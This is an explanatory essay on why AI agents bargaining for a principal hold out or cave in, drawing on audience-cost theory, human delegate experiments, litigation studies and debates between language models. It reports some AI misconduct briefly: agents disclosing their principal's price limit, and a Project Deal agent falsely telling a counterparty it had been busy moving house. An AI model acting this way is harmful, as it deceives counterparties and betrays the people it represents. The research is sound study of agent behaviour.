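# Why AI agents acting for a principal may refuse to back down

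## Audience costs, delegated bargaining and four explanations of firmness

People and firms have begun to let language models act for them. The models haggle with suppliers, dispute bills, argue one side of a debate and, in research settings, play national leaders in a crisis. Some of these agents hold to a position long after the case for it has weakened. In one set of simulated nuclear crises, models playing rival leaders went through twenty-one games without a concession. Other agents have the opposite fault and give away their client's money as soon as the other side applies pressure. Research on the subject borrows from bargaining theory and the study of threats between states, where scholars had learned a good deal about refusing to back down before language models existed.

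A woman asks an AI agent to sell her used bicycle. A dealer has a standing offer of $200 for it. An online buyer would pay up to $260, but the agent does not know this and announces that $280 is its final price. The buyer offers $240, the agent repeats that $280 is final, and the buyer leaves. The bicycle goes to the dealer for $40 less than the buyer offered, though the owner would have readily accepted the $240.

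The owner in this story is the *principal*, the person, firm or state for whom an agent acts, and the buyer is the *counterparty*, the party on the other side. The dealer's $200 is her *outside option*, what she gets if there is no agreement. Her *reservation value* is the worst price she would accept before walking away. It is close to the outside option but need not equal it. If the trip to the dealer would take $10 worth of her time, she should accept $190 from the buyer. If we ignore the trip, both sides prefer any price between $200 and $260 to no deal, and that range is the *bargaining zone*. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines it as the interval from the seller's lowest acceptable price to the buyer's highest, which exists only when the buyer's highest price is at least the seller's lowest. If the buyer's highest price had been $180,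 there would have been no zone and refusing would have been correct. A *concession* is any move that gives the counterparty more than the agent's previous offer did. *Commitment behaviour* means holding to a stated position, for whatever reason, after the case for it has weakened.

An agent that never concedes can serve its principal badly. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built 1,764 simulated consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales, and scored agents on the duties that the law imposes on a human representative. The counterparty walked away from one reference agent, a simple script that never conceded, in 97 per cent of scenarios. That script reached the right outcome in 13 per cent, mostly where walking away was right anyway. The 97 per cent partly reflects the set-up, since the counterparty was also a script, with a rule for leaving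 after repeated extreme demands. A script that took the first offer did even worse and never represented its principal properly.

The seventeen language models in the same test sometimes told the counterparty their principal's limit, in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes depending on the model. One agent asked for a $165 credit on an internet bill and added, in the same sentence, that its client would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The deal closed at $145. An agent can therefore sound tough while revealing its principal's limit, which is a reason to measure firmness by offers and outcomes and put little weight on tone.

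### What it costs to back down

Unlike the bicycle agent, political leaders sometimes gain by being stubborn. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of how. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an *audience cost*, a loss for retreating from a threat or position that others saw.

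Suppose two states both want a piece of territory worth 100. One of them has a 0.4 chance of winning a fight, and fighting brings losses worth 60 whatever the result. Its expected payoff from fighting is 0.4 × 100 − 60 = −20. Quitting yields 0, so it quits. Now suppose its leader has publicly threatened war, so retreating would carry an audience cost of 30 in lost votes and credibility. Quitting now yields −30 and fighting still yields −20, so the state fights, even though its army and the territory are the same as before. Fighting is the better choice whenever the audience cost exceeds 20.

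In the full model, the audience cost grows as the confrontation continues, and only the side that quits incurs it. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) analyzes the case where this cost grows at a steady rate. If both states have the payoffs above, and the cost rises by 5 a day for state A and 2 a day for state B, A reaches the threshold of 20 on day 4 and B on day 10. From day 4, A would rather attack than quit, while B would still rather quit than fight, so B would have to give way. B can foresee this, and waiting would only raise its cost of retreat, so it quits at the start and A gets the 100 at no cost. This reasoning leads to Fearon's main result, that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Observable military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

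That outcome depends on each side knowing that the other would quit if quitting were in its interest. Özyurt drops this assumption and gives each state some probability of being "resolved", meaning that it never backs down. Ordinary states can then bluff by imitating resolved ones, and in equilibrium they quit at random times. The state with the *lower* audience costs has to quit at the higher rate, because the other side, with its higher audience costs, will keep delaying only if its opponent has a good chance of quitting. With the numbers above, B starts out quitting at a rate of 5 per cent a day and A at 2 per cent. Each day that B does not quit is therefore stronger evidence that it never will, and B builds a reputation for resolve faster. If the odds that a state is resolved exceed the ratio of the prize to the cost of war, here 100 to 20 or five to one, the advantage passes to B, so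 higher audience costs can hurt a state when everyone already expects stubbornness.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a large audience cost can work. It can reveal resolve, because a state that would not fight dares not make the threat, or it can create resolve, by making a state fight when it would otherwise have retreated. Created resolve deters just as well, but if the challenger cannot be deterred, a dispute that would have ended in retreat ends in war. Survey experiments and historical studies have found signs that audiences punish retreat, but Sawada and colleagues judge the evidence weaker that the punishment is usually large enough to keep anyone from backing down.

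### Sending someone who cannot concede

The economist Thomas Schelling had approached the same problem from the negotiator's side. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagines a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer and that the seller would give up for $16,000 if there were no better offer. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, but each knows the other could concede a little more, so logic alone doesn't determine where they stop. Schelling argues that bargaining ends when one side visibly makes itself unable to concede.

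A principal can make a bargaining position firm by using an agent who has no authority to concede. If a company's board authorises its buyer to spend at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, a seller who knows this can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer's inability to agree to more is a bargaining advantage. An agent may also have incentives that the principal lacks. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist settling out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Schelling (1980), in a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that it can even be rational to choose an irrational agent. In one game there, a player who gives the final move to an agent with different payoffs nets 3, even after paying the agent out of the winnings, compared with 1 if he had decided for himself.

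This tactic makes sense for either side alone but causes trouble when both use it. If the seller has also sent an agent with orders to accept no less than $19,000, neither agent can move and there is no sale. The principals together lose a gain of at least $4,000, even though a range of prices would have benefited both. In Schelling's version, the two parties bargain by letter, and each signs a binding commitment before the other's arrives.

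A commitment helps in bargaining only if the other side can see it. Otherwise it is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility". An AI agent's counterparty normally cannot read the agent's instructions, and so cannot tell an agent that will never concede from one that is bluffing. A principal with a secretly rigid agent therefore risks stalemate and gains little bargaining power. This could change if AI agents in general became known for rigidity. Sawada and colleagues point to evidence that people already perceive automated military systems as a commitment device. But such a reputation would attach to the agents on both sides, as in the case of the two letters.

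### Why a model only looks as if it had audience costs

In Fearon's account, a leader who backs down loses votes. In one of Schelling's examples, a union official who has told the members that anything under $2 an hour is failure risks losing his job if he accepts less. A language model that backs down from "$280, final" while selling someone's bicycle loses nothing comparable, since it holds no office and doesn't own the bicycle. If it acts as though backing down would be harmful, the reason must be something other than this kind of personal loss.

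An agent's firmness may come from its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Such a buyer has something to lose if one supplier succeeds by holding out and the others learn to do the same. An agent that stands firm for this reason is accounting for a real loss to its principal rather than to itself, and it may be right to do so.

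The model may instead be imitating people. It has learned from writing by and about people who had reason to fear losing face, and it can reproduce their conduct without sharing their reasons. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. One agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. If so, an agent could presumably imitate a fear of embarrassment too, though the incident did not involve stubbornness and proves little about firmness directly.

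The two look alike from the outside. Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom tell whether a human bargainer's visible tactic is calculated, intuitive or inadvertent. A model's written reasons do not settle the question, because a model can imitate reasons too. It is safer to say that a model behaves *as if* it faced audience costs, and then to vary its circumstances and see when the behaviour stops.

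### When firm is too firm

Refusing an offer is not in itself a mistake, because firmness sometimes benefits the principal. An agent has been too firm if its principal, knowing the relevant facts and considering the effect on future disputes, would have preferred to concede.

A little algebra makes this usable. Let *x* be the offer on the table, *y* the better terms for which the agent is holding out, *p* the chance of getting them, *o* the outside option, and *R* the value in later disputes of having held out in this one. Refusing is right when

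*p·y* + (1 − *p*)·*o* + *R* > *x*.

For the bicycle, *x* is 240, *y* is 280 and *o* is 200. The owner sells one bicycle in ten years, so *R* is zero, and refusal pays only if the chance that the buyer comes up to $280 is better than one half. An agent that put the chance at 0.3 and still refused would give up $240 for an expected $224. For a shop with the same numbers that sells bicycles every week in a small town where customers talk to each other about prices, *R* might easily be worth more than the $16 expected loss, and the same refusal would then be good representation.

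The test applies to what the agent could have known when it refused, because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether refusing was sensible. Schelling's argument adds a complication, because a principal might deliberately send a rigid agent and regret it only in the one case where the other side did not back down. If the counterparty knew about the rigidity beforehand, the fair comparison is between the rigid agent and a flexible one across all the disputes in which the agent will serve. If the counterparty did not know, the rigidity brought no advantage to offset the lost deal.

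The weak point is *R*, because nobody observes it and an advocate of toughness can always assume it is large enough to excuse a refusal. Asking the principal is a partial remedy. In Liu's benchmark the agent can do this, though it uses one turn, whereas the agents in Project Deal never checked back with their humans. If an experiment has no principal to ask, researchers can at least set *R* to zero by making the dispute private and telling the agent that there will be no further disputes.

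### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

*Over-advocacy* is pressing the principal's side beyond the point at which the informed principal would rather concede. It might be encouraged by *assistant training*, the training after pretraining that makes a model helpful to users, partly by learning from human preferences. This training might teach a model to give too much weight to whichever side it serves. Role sycophancy, which is favouring the user's side because the user holds it, may contribute. One could test for over-advocacy by giving one model the same facts in two roles. The evidence would be that the model, as a neutral adviser, says the owner should take the $240 but, as her agent, turns it down in a private sale with no later dealings and under a plainly worded prompt. The agent would have no reputation to protect and no order to be tough, and the neutral answer would show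 that the model can do the calculation. Even this result would show only that taking a side has an effect. To attribute the effect to assistant training, one would also need to test the same model from before that training, because human delegates, who were never trained as assistants, might over-advocate too.

An agent might instead refuse to back down because of what observers would infer about how it will act in later disputes, which is *reputation reasoning*. Schelling's essay suggests a test for this. A negotiator can stake a reputation only if outsiders will learn both the opening position and the final outcome, and only if there are other negotiations to protect, whether with third parties or with the same counterparty. An agent that softens when the dispute is secret and final was probably thinking about reputation. If it is just as firm under those conditions, its remarks about credibility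 don't explain its refusal. Schelling also observes that a committed negotiator who needs to retreat looks for a way to reinterpret the original position so that the retreat looks consistent. An agent guarding a reputation should readily accept such a reinterpretation.

With *scenario compliance*, the agent is firm because of the prompt's wording or the game's scoring rules. A researcher can test this by changing the wording or the scoring, leaving the principal's real stakes alone, and seeing whether the firmness changes too. In something close to this test, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, in which a buyer and a seller had to settle a quantity and a payment. The prompts stated how patient each side was, measured by how much of a deal's value remained after another round of talks. Those stated numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two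 sides divided the gains. This is competent play, since bargaining theory has long held that the more patient side gets more. But the principal can write any number into the prompt, and an agent told that delay loses little of a deal's value will hold out even for a company that loses money every day.

The tone of a prompt may matter less than the numbers in it. In Project Deal, some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but these instructions had no statistically significant effect on what the agents sold or paid once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had named. This was a friendly market of 69 colleagues, so the result doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere, but it does suggest checking the numbers in a prompt before its tone.

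The most ordinary explanation is *poor bargaining skill*: the agent does not see that the offer is good, or cannot find the trade that would satisfy both sides. If so, agents should sometimes concede too much as well as too little, and stronger models should make fewer of both mistakes under the same prompt. Liang and Xu found the first kind of mistake, and it was rarer in stronger models. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, against 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Excessive zeal for the principal would not explain an agent accepting a loss on its principal's behalf. Deadlock was also rare, with 98.9 per cent of the negotiations ending in agreement. The strongest models took longer to settle than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, and captured more of the available gains, 98.9 per cent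 against 91.0. Holding out for an extra round can therefore be a sign of skill, but only up to a point. The theoretical benchmark was 1.25 rounds, and in the games where delay reduced the gains, it consumed between a fifth and a third of what was possible.

Skill is also harder to check than it looks, because a model can describe a negotiation well and still conduct it badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents took it in early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They responded to the counterparty's wishes without consistently asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring them to spell out a trade before each offer made individual turns look better but did not make the final agreements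 more efficient. In the two-role test of over-advocacy, the neutral adviser therefore has to say yes or no to the actual $240 offer, because a good summary of the buyer's position would not show that the model could identify the offer as worth taking.

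## People who bargain for others: the human experiments

Human negotiators also turn down deals that their own side would have wanted. Since they never went through assistant training, their behaviour is a useful baseline for language models. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on such negotiators since the 1970s. Political scientists have studied the related question of whether audiences punish retreat as much as Fearon's model requires.

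### What an empty threat costs a president

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence on this question, from a survey of 1,127 American adults. Each of them read a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president says that American forces will push the invaders out if the attack continues, but sends nobody when it does. Both versions end with the neighbour conquered and no American troops involved, so any difference in approval of the president must come from the threat and the retreat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive, its military strength and whether its victory would harm American interests.

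About a third of the respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. This difference of 16 percentage points appeared under a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president had escalated further before giving up. People who disapproved tended to say that the president had damaged the country's credibility, though Tomz treated this evidence as preliminary.

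A sixteen-point loss is substantial, but it would keep a president from retreating only if he would lose less by going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not made this comparison. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

In the model of Sawada and colleagues, a penalty for backing down can lead to war even when it is too small to lock a state into fighting. A small penalty lets a state that would never fight bluff. Its opponent knows this, so it has a reason to test threats, and sometimes it tests a sincere one. War is therefore more frequent than it would be if states showed their resolve in advance by a costly step, such as a large military exercise.

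### Why the penalty is hard to find in real crises

The survey respondents knew exactly what the president had said and done, but the public in a real crisis seldom does, according to Snyder and Borghard (2011) in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. They reviewed the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which fear of a domestic penalty for bluffing had mattered much.

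One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat committed a state to anything it was not already committed to. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or when they would come. When they did issue a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. A vague threat also lets a leader say afterwards that it did not cover what the opponent did, or that a boycott of the Olympics counted as carrying it out.

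The other reasons concern how voters and foreign governments behave. Voters care more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech, and Snyder and Borghard found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. A hawkish public may well punish weakness, but it would do so whether or not the leader had made a threat. Schelling had noticed something similar in the game of chicken, where a person who is publicly invited to play loses face just by declining. Authoritarian governments that received threats from democracies did not seem to reason about them as the theory predicts.

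Historians may find few cases of leaders being punished for empty threats because leaders who fear audience costs avoid threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard recognize this problem, so they read the case histories for what leaders were worried about as well as for what happened to them. They conclude that leaders do avoid reckless bluffs, but mainly because an empty threat is bad policy. That seems a fair reading of the cases, though it rests on judging motives from documents. The histories are compatible with the survey's finding that people dislike a plain broken threat when shown one, since experienced leaders take care not to break a threat so plainly.

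Many simulations used to test language models give the player a fixed list of moves. If the only moves are "hold" and "withdraw", the list leaves out the ambiguous options in between, which human leaders often use. A model that never withdraws in such a game is not necessarily more rigid than a human leader, because the human would have looked for a third option.

### Breaking one's word, or threatening at all

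In Tomz's two stories, the president who made the empty threat both threatened war and broke his word, while the other president did neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences punish both acts. They call the penalty for threatening force at all a belligerence cost, and distinguish it from the traditional penalty for inconsistency.

In an invented example, 60 per cent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 per cent of one who threatens and keeps his word, and 44 per cent of one who threatens and retreats. Comparing the first and the last gives an audience cost of 16 points. But the president loses 8 of those points by making the threat at all. Only the other 8 depend on whether he then backs down, so only those give him a reason not to. This division is rough, since the president who keeps his word also takes the country into a war,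 which some people will dislike for its own sake. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the mix of the two penalties depends on who is in the audience.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, reasoned that a public that values consistency should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In their survey experiment, the president lost support either way, but lost more for abandoning a threat than for abandoning a promise to stay out. Inconsistency therefore mattered, but if people cared only about inconsistency, the two losses should have been about equal. Something about retreat itself, or about what people take it to reveal, increased the loss of support.

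Respondents may simply take backing down as a sign that the president is bad at the job, since he made a threat that failed. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the earlier survey stories mix several such mechanisms, including the three named in its title, which are incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency. The researchers behind a 2019 Duck of Minerva post, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, gave some American respondents the standard story and others a placebo version. They raise a related objection, that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians whatever the subject. If so, the drop in approval is weak evidence that respondents care about national reputation.

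The same confusion can arise with a language model, which may refuse to lower its "final" price to protect a reputation or only to avoid contradicting what it wrote two turns earlier. Making the dispute secret and final would help distinguish these two explanations, because a tendency to stay consistent should not depend on who hears about the price.

### Negotiating while the constituent watches

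All of these surveys measure the audience, so they do not show what a negotiator does when an audience is present. Better evidence on that comes from a group of psychologists around Dean Pruitt and Peter Carnevale. In their experiments, students negotiated on behalf of a *constituent*, the psychologists' word for the principal.

A typical task had a buyer and a seller agree on prices for several household appliances. Each side knew privately how much every price was worth to it, and some appliances mattered more to one side than to the other. In a simplified version with two appliances, the best price on irons is worth 2,000 points to the buyer and the best price on typewriters 800, while for the seller it is the other way round. If they split the difference on both, each gets 1,000 + 400 = 1,400. If the buyer gets the best price on irons and the seller the best price on typewriters, each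 gets 2,000. To find that deal, at least one of them has to reveal which appliance matters more and then give way completely on the other, which an onlooker could easily mistake for weakness.

Being watched made such deals harder to reach. Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979), in *Looking Tough*, had some negotiators bargain while their constituent watched and others bargain unobserved. The observed negotiators relied more on pressure and argument. Their agreements were worth less to the two sides together, and the constituents whose presence made them act tough shared in the loss. In the example, observed negotiators would tend to end up nearer to 1,400 than to 2,000.

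In this research, negotiators were accountable if their constituent would later judge their performance and had a say in their reward, whether or not anyone was observing them. In *Looking and Competing*, Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer (1981) varied both how accountable the negotiators were and whether the two could see each other or had a barrier between them. Accountability was most harmful when they were face to face. With the barrier in place, accountable negotiators were much less inclined to compete. This is hard to explain if accountability puts a fixed amount of pressure on the negotiator, because the constituent had the same power in both cases. It suggests that the accountable negotiators were also trying to dominate the person opposite, and that the barrier interfered with this.

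In *Accountability to Constituents*, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) found a case in which accountability helped. When negotiators were told to expect further cooperative dealings with the other side, those accountable to a constituent reached better agreements than those who were not. Accountable negotiators who weren't told this were more combative and reached worse agreements than their unaccountable counterparts. The simplest explanation is that accountable people try harder to do what they think the constituent wants. On this account, they assume the constituent wants them to fight if they know nothing else, but they work at good relations when the circumstances plainly call for it.

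These experiments mostly measured the joint value of the agreement, so they are better evidence about poor deals than about talks that break down. In *Negotiation and Mediation*, a 1992 review of the wider literature, Carnevale and Pruitt found that representatives who must answer to a constituent generally concede more slowly than people bargaining for themselves and have more trouble reaching agreement. Most participants were students playing for small sums over an hour or so, and an experienced professional buyer might be less easily unsettled by an observer.

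### How confidence alone can prevent a settlement

A negotiator who is too sure of winning can also refuse a good offer, even when nobody is watching. This is easy to see in lawsuits, where the alternative to settling is a trial and each side has to guess how it would end.

Suppose a claim is worth 100 and a trial would cost each side 10. If the plaintiff thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of winning, he expects 50 from the trial less 10 in costs, so he should accept any settlement above 40. If the defendant also gives herself a 50 per cent chance, she expects to pay 50 plus 10 in costs, so she should pay any settlement below 60. The bargaining zone therefore runs from 40 to 60, and its width of 20 equals the combined trial costs that the two sides would save by settling.

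Now suppose each side thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. The plaintiff expects to get 65 (75 − 10) from a trial and will accept no less. The defendant thinks the plaintiff has only a 25 per cent chance, so she expects to pay 35 (25 + 10) and will offer no more. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they go to court. If the plaintiff's true chance was 50 per cent, the plaintiff gets 40 on average and the defendant pays 60. Settling at 50 would have left each of them 10 better off.

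In general, if *a* and *b* are the chances that the plaintiff and the defendant each give themselves, a settlement is possible only when

100·(*a* + *b* − 1) ≤ 20,

which means that the two chances may add up to at most 120 per cent. At 60 per cent each, 50 is the only price left. One overconfident side can be enough to prevent a deal, since a plaintiff at 75 per cent wants at least 65 while a defendant at a sober 50 per cent stops at 60. Higher trial costs make room for more overconfidence, and a larger claim with the same costs leaves less.

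Each side in this example correctly refuses an offer that looks worse than its outside option, without bluffing or trying to save face. The only mistake is in the estimate of what that option is worth. Someone who sees only the offers could not tell such a litigant from one who is protecting a reputation, so an experimenter has to ask for the estimate separately. Language models that debate each other also tend to give estimates of their own chances of winning that cannot both be right.

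### Learning one's side before or after reading the file

In the early 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer built an experiment around this problem, described in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993). They took the file of a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision, and paired students as plaintiff and defendant. Both students read the same testimony, police reports and maps, then had 30 minutes to settle while court costs mounted. If they failed, the award was whatever a Texas judge had decided after reading the same file. The students bargained for real money, at one dollar for every $10,000 in the case.

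Before the talks, each student wrote down what the judge would award and what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. A good guess about the judge earned a bonus, and the other side never saw the answers, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses about the judge were still about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and their estimates of a fair settlement were about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses about the judge were further apart were less likely to settle.

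That last finding is only a correlation, and quarrelsome people might both guess badly and bargain badly. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, therefore varied when students learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the file, as in the earlier study, and the others learned them afterwards. Everything else was the same, including the roles themselves and the money students could earn.

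| | Role known before reading | Role known only after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | about $18,600 | about $6,900 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Fewer than a hundred pairs took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. Students in both groups had the same reasons to want their side to win when they negotiated, but only one group had wanted it while reading, which suggests that the problem begins during reading. A reader who already has a side seems to notice and remember the evidence that favours it, and later mistakes the resulting impression for a fair view of the case.

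The gap also fits the settlement arithmetic fairly well. With a claim of 100 and total trial costs of 20, a gap of 18.6 between the two forecasts would leave the average pair just able to settle, and many pairs must have been further apart. The comparison is loose because the costs in the experiment grew over time. The students may also have rejected offers as unfair even when they could see that accepting would be profitable.

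Warning people about the bias did not help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) found that students who had read about it expected their opponent to be biased but did not change their own behaviour. Requiring students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating worked much better. Only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of pairs without the instruction.

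These students were not fully delegates, since they kept the money they won, and greed could have biased their reading. Competitive debaters come closer to an agent's position, because they argue whichever side they draw. They still have a personal motive, since they want to win the debate, but they gain nothing if their side's policy is adopted. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters at international tournaments and found that, even before they began arguing, their beliefs had shifted towards the side they had drawn.

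### The watcher, the judge and the side

Pruitt and Carnevale's negotiators all had a side, whether or not anyone was watching, so their experiments show what an observer or a judge adds to the effect of having a side. The lawsuit experiments had no constituents or onlookers, yet more than a quarter of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle. Being given a side is evidently enough to make some negotiations fail without an audience. The size of this effect is less certain, because even the students who learned their roles late had a side by the time they bargained. Some of their 6 per cent of failures may have come from having a side, and some from ordinary bad bargaining.

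An experimenter can vary the same conditions one at a time for a language model, telling it that the principal will or will not read the transcript, and will or will not rate its work afterwards. The experimenter can also vary when the model learns its role. Most prompts give the role before the documents, which is the order that produced the 28 per cent. To reverse it, the experimenter would give the model the file alone, have it write down a forecast of the award, and only then say whom it represents. If the model then bargains much more flexibly, much of its firmness came from reading the file as an advocate, as it did for the law students.

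## Debates in which both sides grow surer of winning

When two sides debate and one of them must win, their chances of winning add up to 100 per cent. If each claims a 75 per cent chance, at least one is too confident, and we know this without deciding who argued better. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to measure how well language models judge their own chances while they argue for a side.

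Ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds. Each argued an assigned side and, after each speech, placed a bet between 0 and 100 on winning. Prasad and Nguyen read this bet as the model's estimate of its chance. In the main condition, two different models debated and kept their bets private. In the other three conditions, a model debated a copy of itself. The copies bet privately in the first, bet privately after the prompt told them their chance was exactly 50 per cent in the second, and could see each other's bets in the third.

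| Condition | Average first bet | Average last bet | Rise | Two average last bets added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.4 | 166.6 |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 | 150.4 |
| Copies told that the odds were even | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 114.2 |
| Copies, bets visible to the opponent | 63.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 | 148.4 |

If the models judged their chances well, their bets would average 50 in every row. A strong model may be right to bet 80 against a weak one, but then the weak one should bet 20. In 61.7 per cent of the debates between different models, both sides claimed at least a 75 per cent chance of winning.

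The rise in confidence is more surprising than the high starting level. By the last bet, each model had read its opponent's case and the opponent's attacks on its own. A speech that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, and most pairs of bets already added up to more than 100%, so some bets should have fallen.

The copies that were told the odds were even give the clearest result, although their error is the smallest. Their average confidence in winning started at 50.0, presumably because most of them repeated the number in the prompt. It rose to 57.1 by the end, even though two copies debating each other cannot both have a better than even chance of winning. Telling them the odds therefore corrected their initial confidence but did not stop it from rising.

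The experiment used only six motions, and all ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the bets with the much stronger models of 2026, so the exact percentages may well be out of date.

### From a bet to a refused settlement

In the lawsuit from the previous section, the two sides could settle between 40 and 60 when each put its chance of winning at 50 per cent. At 57 per cent each, the range shrinks to between about 47 and 53. At 75 per cent each, trial costs would have to rise from 10 to 25 a side before any settlement suited both. The copies with private bets exceeded the lawsuit's limit of 120 for the sum of the two estimates from their first bet, since two estimates of 64 add up to 128.

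None of the debaters was offered a settlement, however, and an agent might report a 75 per cent chance of winning and still accept one. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) makes this more plausible. Models stated how confident they were about future events and then placed bets at market odds, and their bets often did not match their stated confidence. In the debates, the "bet" was really another statement of confidence, so it may be a poor guide to how the model would respond to an actual offer.

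A small change to the experiment would directly measure whether debaters refuse to concede, which the existing design cannot do. The researchers could make a win worth 100 points and a loss worth zero, then, after the second speech, offer each debater 60 points to stop. A debater that believes its stated 75 per cent chance of winning should refuse, and one that accepts either doesn't believe the figure or doesn't act on it.

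### Betting in front of the opponent

If models behave as though backing down in public would hurt them, their public bets should differ from their private ones. A debater might open high to intimidate the opponent and then hesitate to lower its bet. Prasad and Nguyen found neither pattern. Opening bets averaged 63.5 in public and 64.1 in private, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about seven times in ten if visibility made no difference (p = 0.708). Public bets did not rise faster than private ones either.

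This counts slightly against the audience reading, but it is a weak test. The only audience was the opponent. In Fearon's model, a leader's own public punishes the leader for retreating, and in Pruitt and Carnevale's experiments, the constituent's presence made negotiators act tough. An opponent has no such power over a debater. A bet is also a forecast rather than a threat, so someone who lowers it from 70 to 60 has not gone back on anything they said they would do.

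Another problem with the comparison is that each model took its public position in its speeches, which the opponent could see in all four conditions. Making the bets visible therefore added just one number to an already public exchange. A stronger test would let debaters concede points and would put the principal in the audience.

Prasad and Nguyen also noticed that a model's private notes sometimes differed from the confidence it reported. Notes that were consistently less confident than the visible bets would suggest bluffing. Occasional mismatches are much weaker evidence, because a model that handles numbers imprecisely would produce them too.

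### Belief in the side and belief in the skill

A debater may expect to win because it thinks its side of the motion is right or because it thinks it argues better than its opponent. The difference matters to a principal because an agent that overrates its own skill might become more willing to back down after learning that the counterparty's agent is just as good, while an agent that overrates its case probably will not.

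A model that knows it is debating its own copy has no reason to think itself the better debater. In these debates, the models' private opening bets were 8.8 points lower than in debates between different models, so belief in superior skill may explain some of the excess confidence in the main condition. But bets against copies were still 14 points above an even chance, which superior skill cannot justify.

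Models also overrate themselves when they have no side to defend, so having a side may not fully explain the 14 points. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and chatbots estimated their own performance on tasks. After the task, people became somewhat more modest, while the chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident, even when they had done poorly. The data covered two years of successive models, so the pattern was not limited to one release.

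Discussion can also inflate confidence among models on the same side. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model discussed a problem to find the right answer together. On difficult arithmetic problems, the model Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 per cent after discussion but was right 14.4 per cent of the time. Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy. On one set of hard general-knowledge questions, the model Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it checked its work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after discussion. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy between the copies, which is nearly the opposite of stubbornness.

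*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect, and either could switch to the other's answer. Their confidence in the answer they finally agreed on rose drastically. Models that switched often became more confident in the opponent's answer than they had been in their own. The prompt told both models to be confident, so the high level of confidence means little. But confidence often rose even in models that had just given in, so growing surer during a debate is evidently not limited to advocates who refuse to budge.

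Prasad and Nguyen's design lacks an observer, a further copy of the model that has no side, reads the same speeches and bets at the same moments. One observer should bet on the proposition and another, separately, on the opposition. Suppose both debaters finish at 75. If both observers bet 50, the debaters' whole 25-point excess comes from taking part. If both observers bet 60, 10 of those points come from the way models answer this kind of question, and having a side is needed to explain only the other 15. If the observers' bets also rise from round to round, that much of the rise in the debaters' bets is not due to advocacy either.

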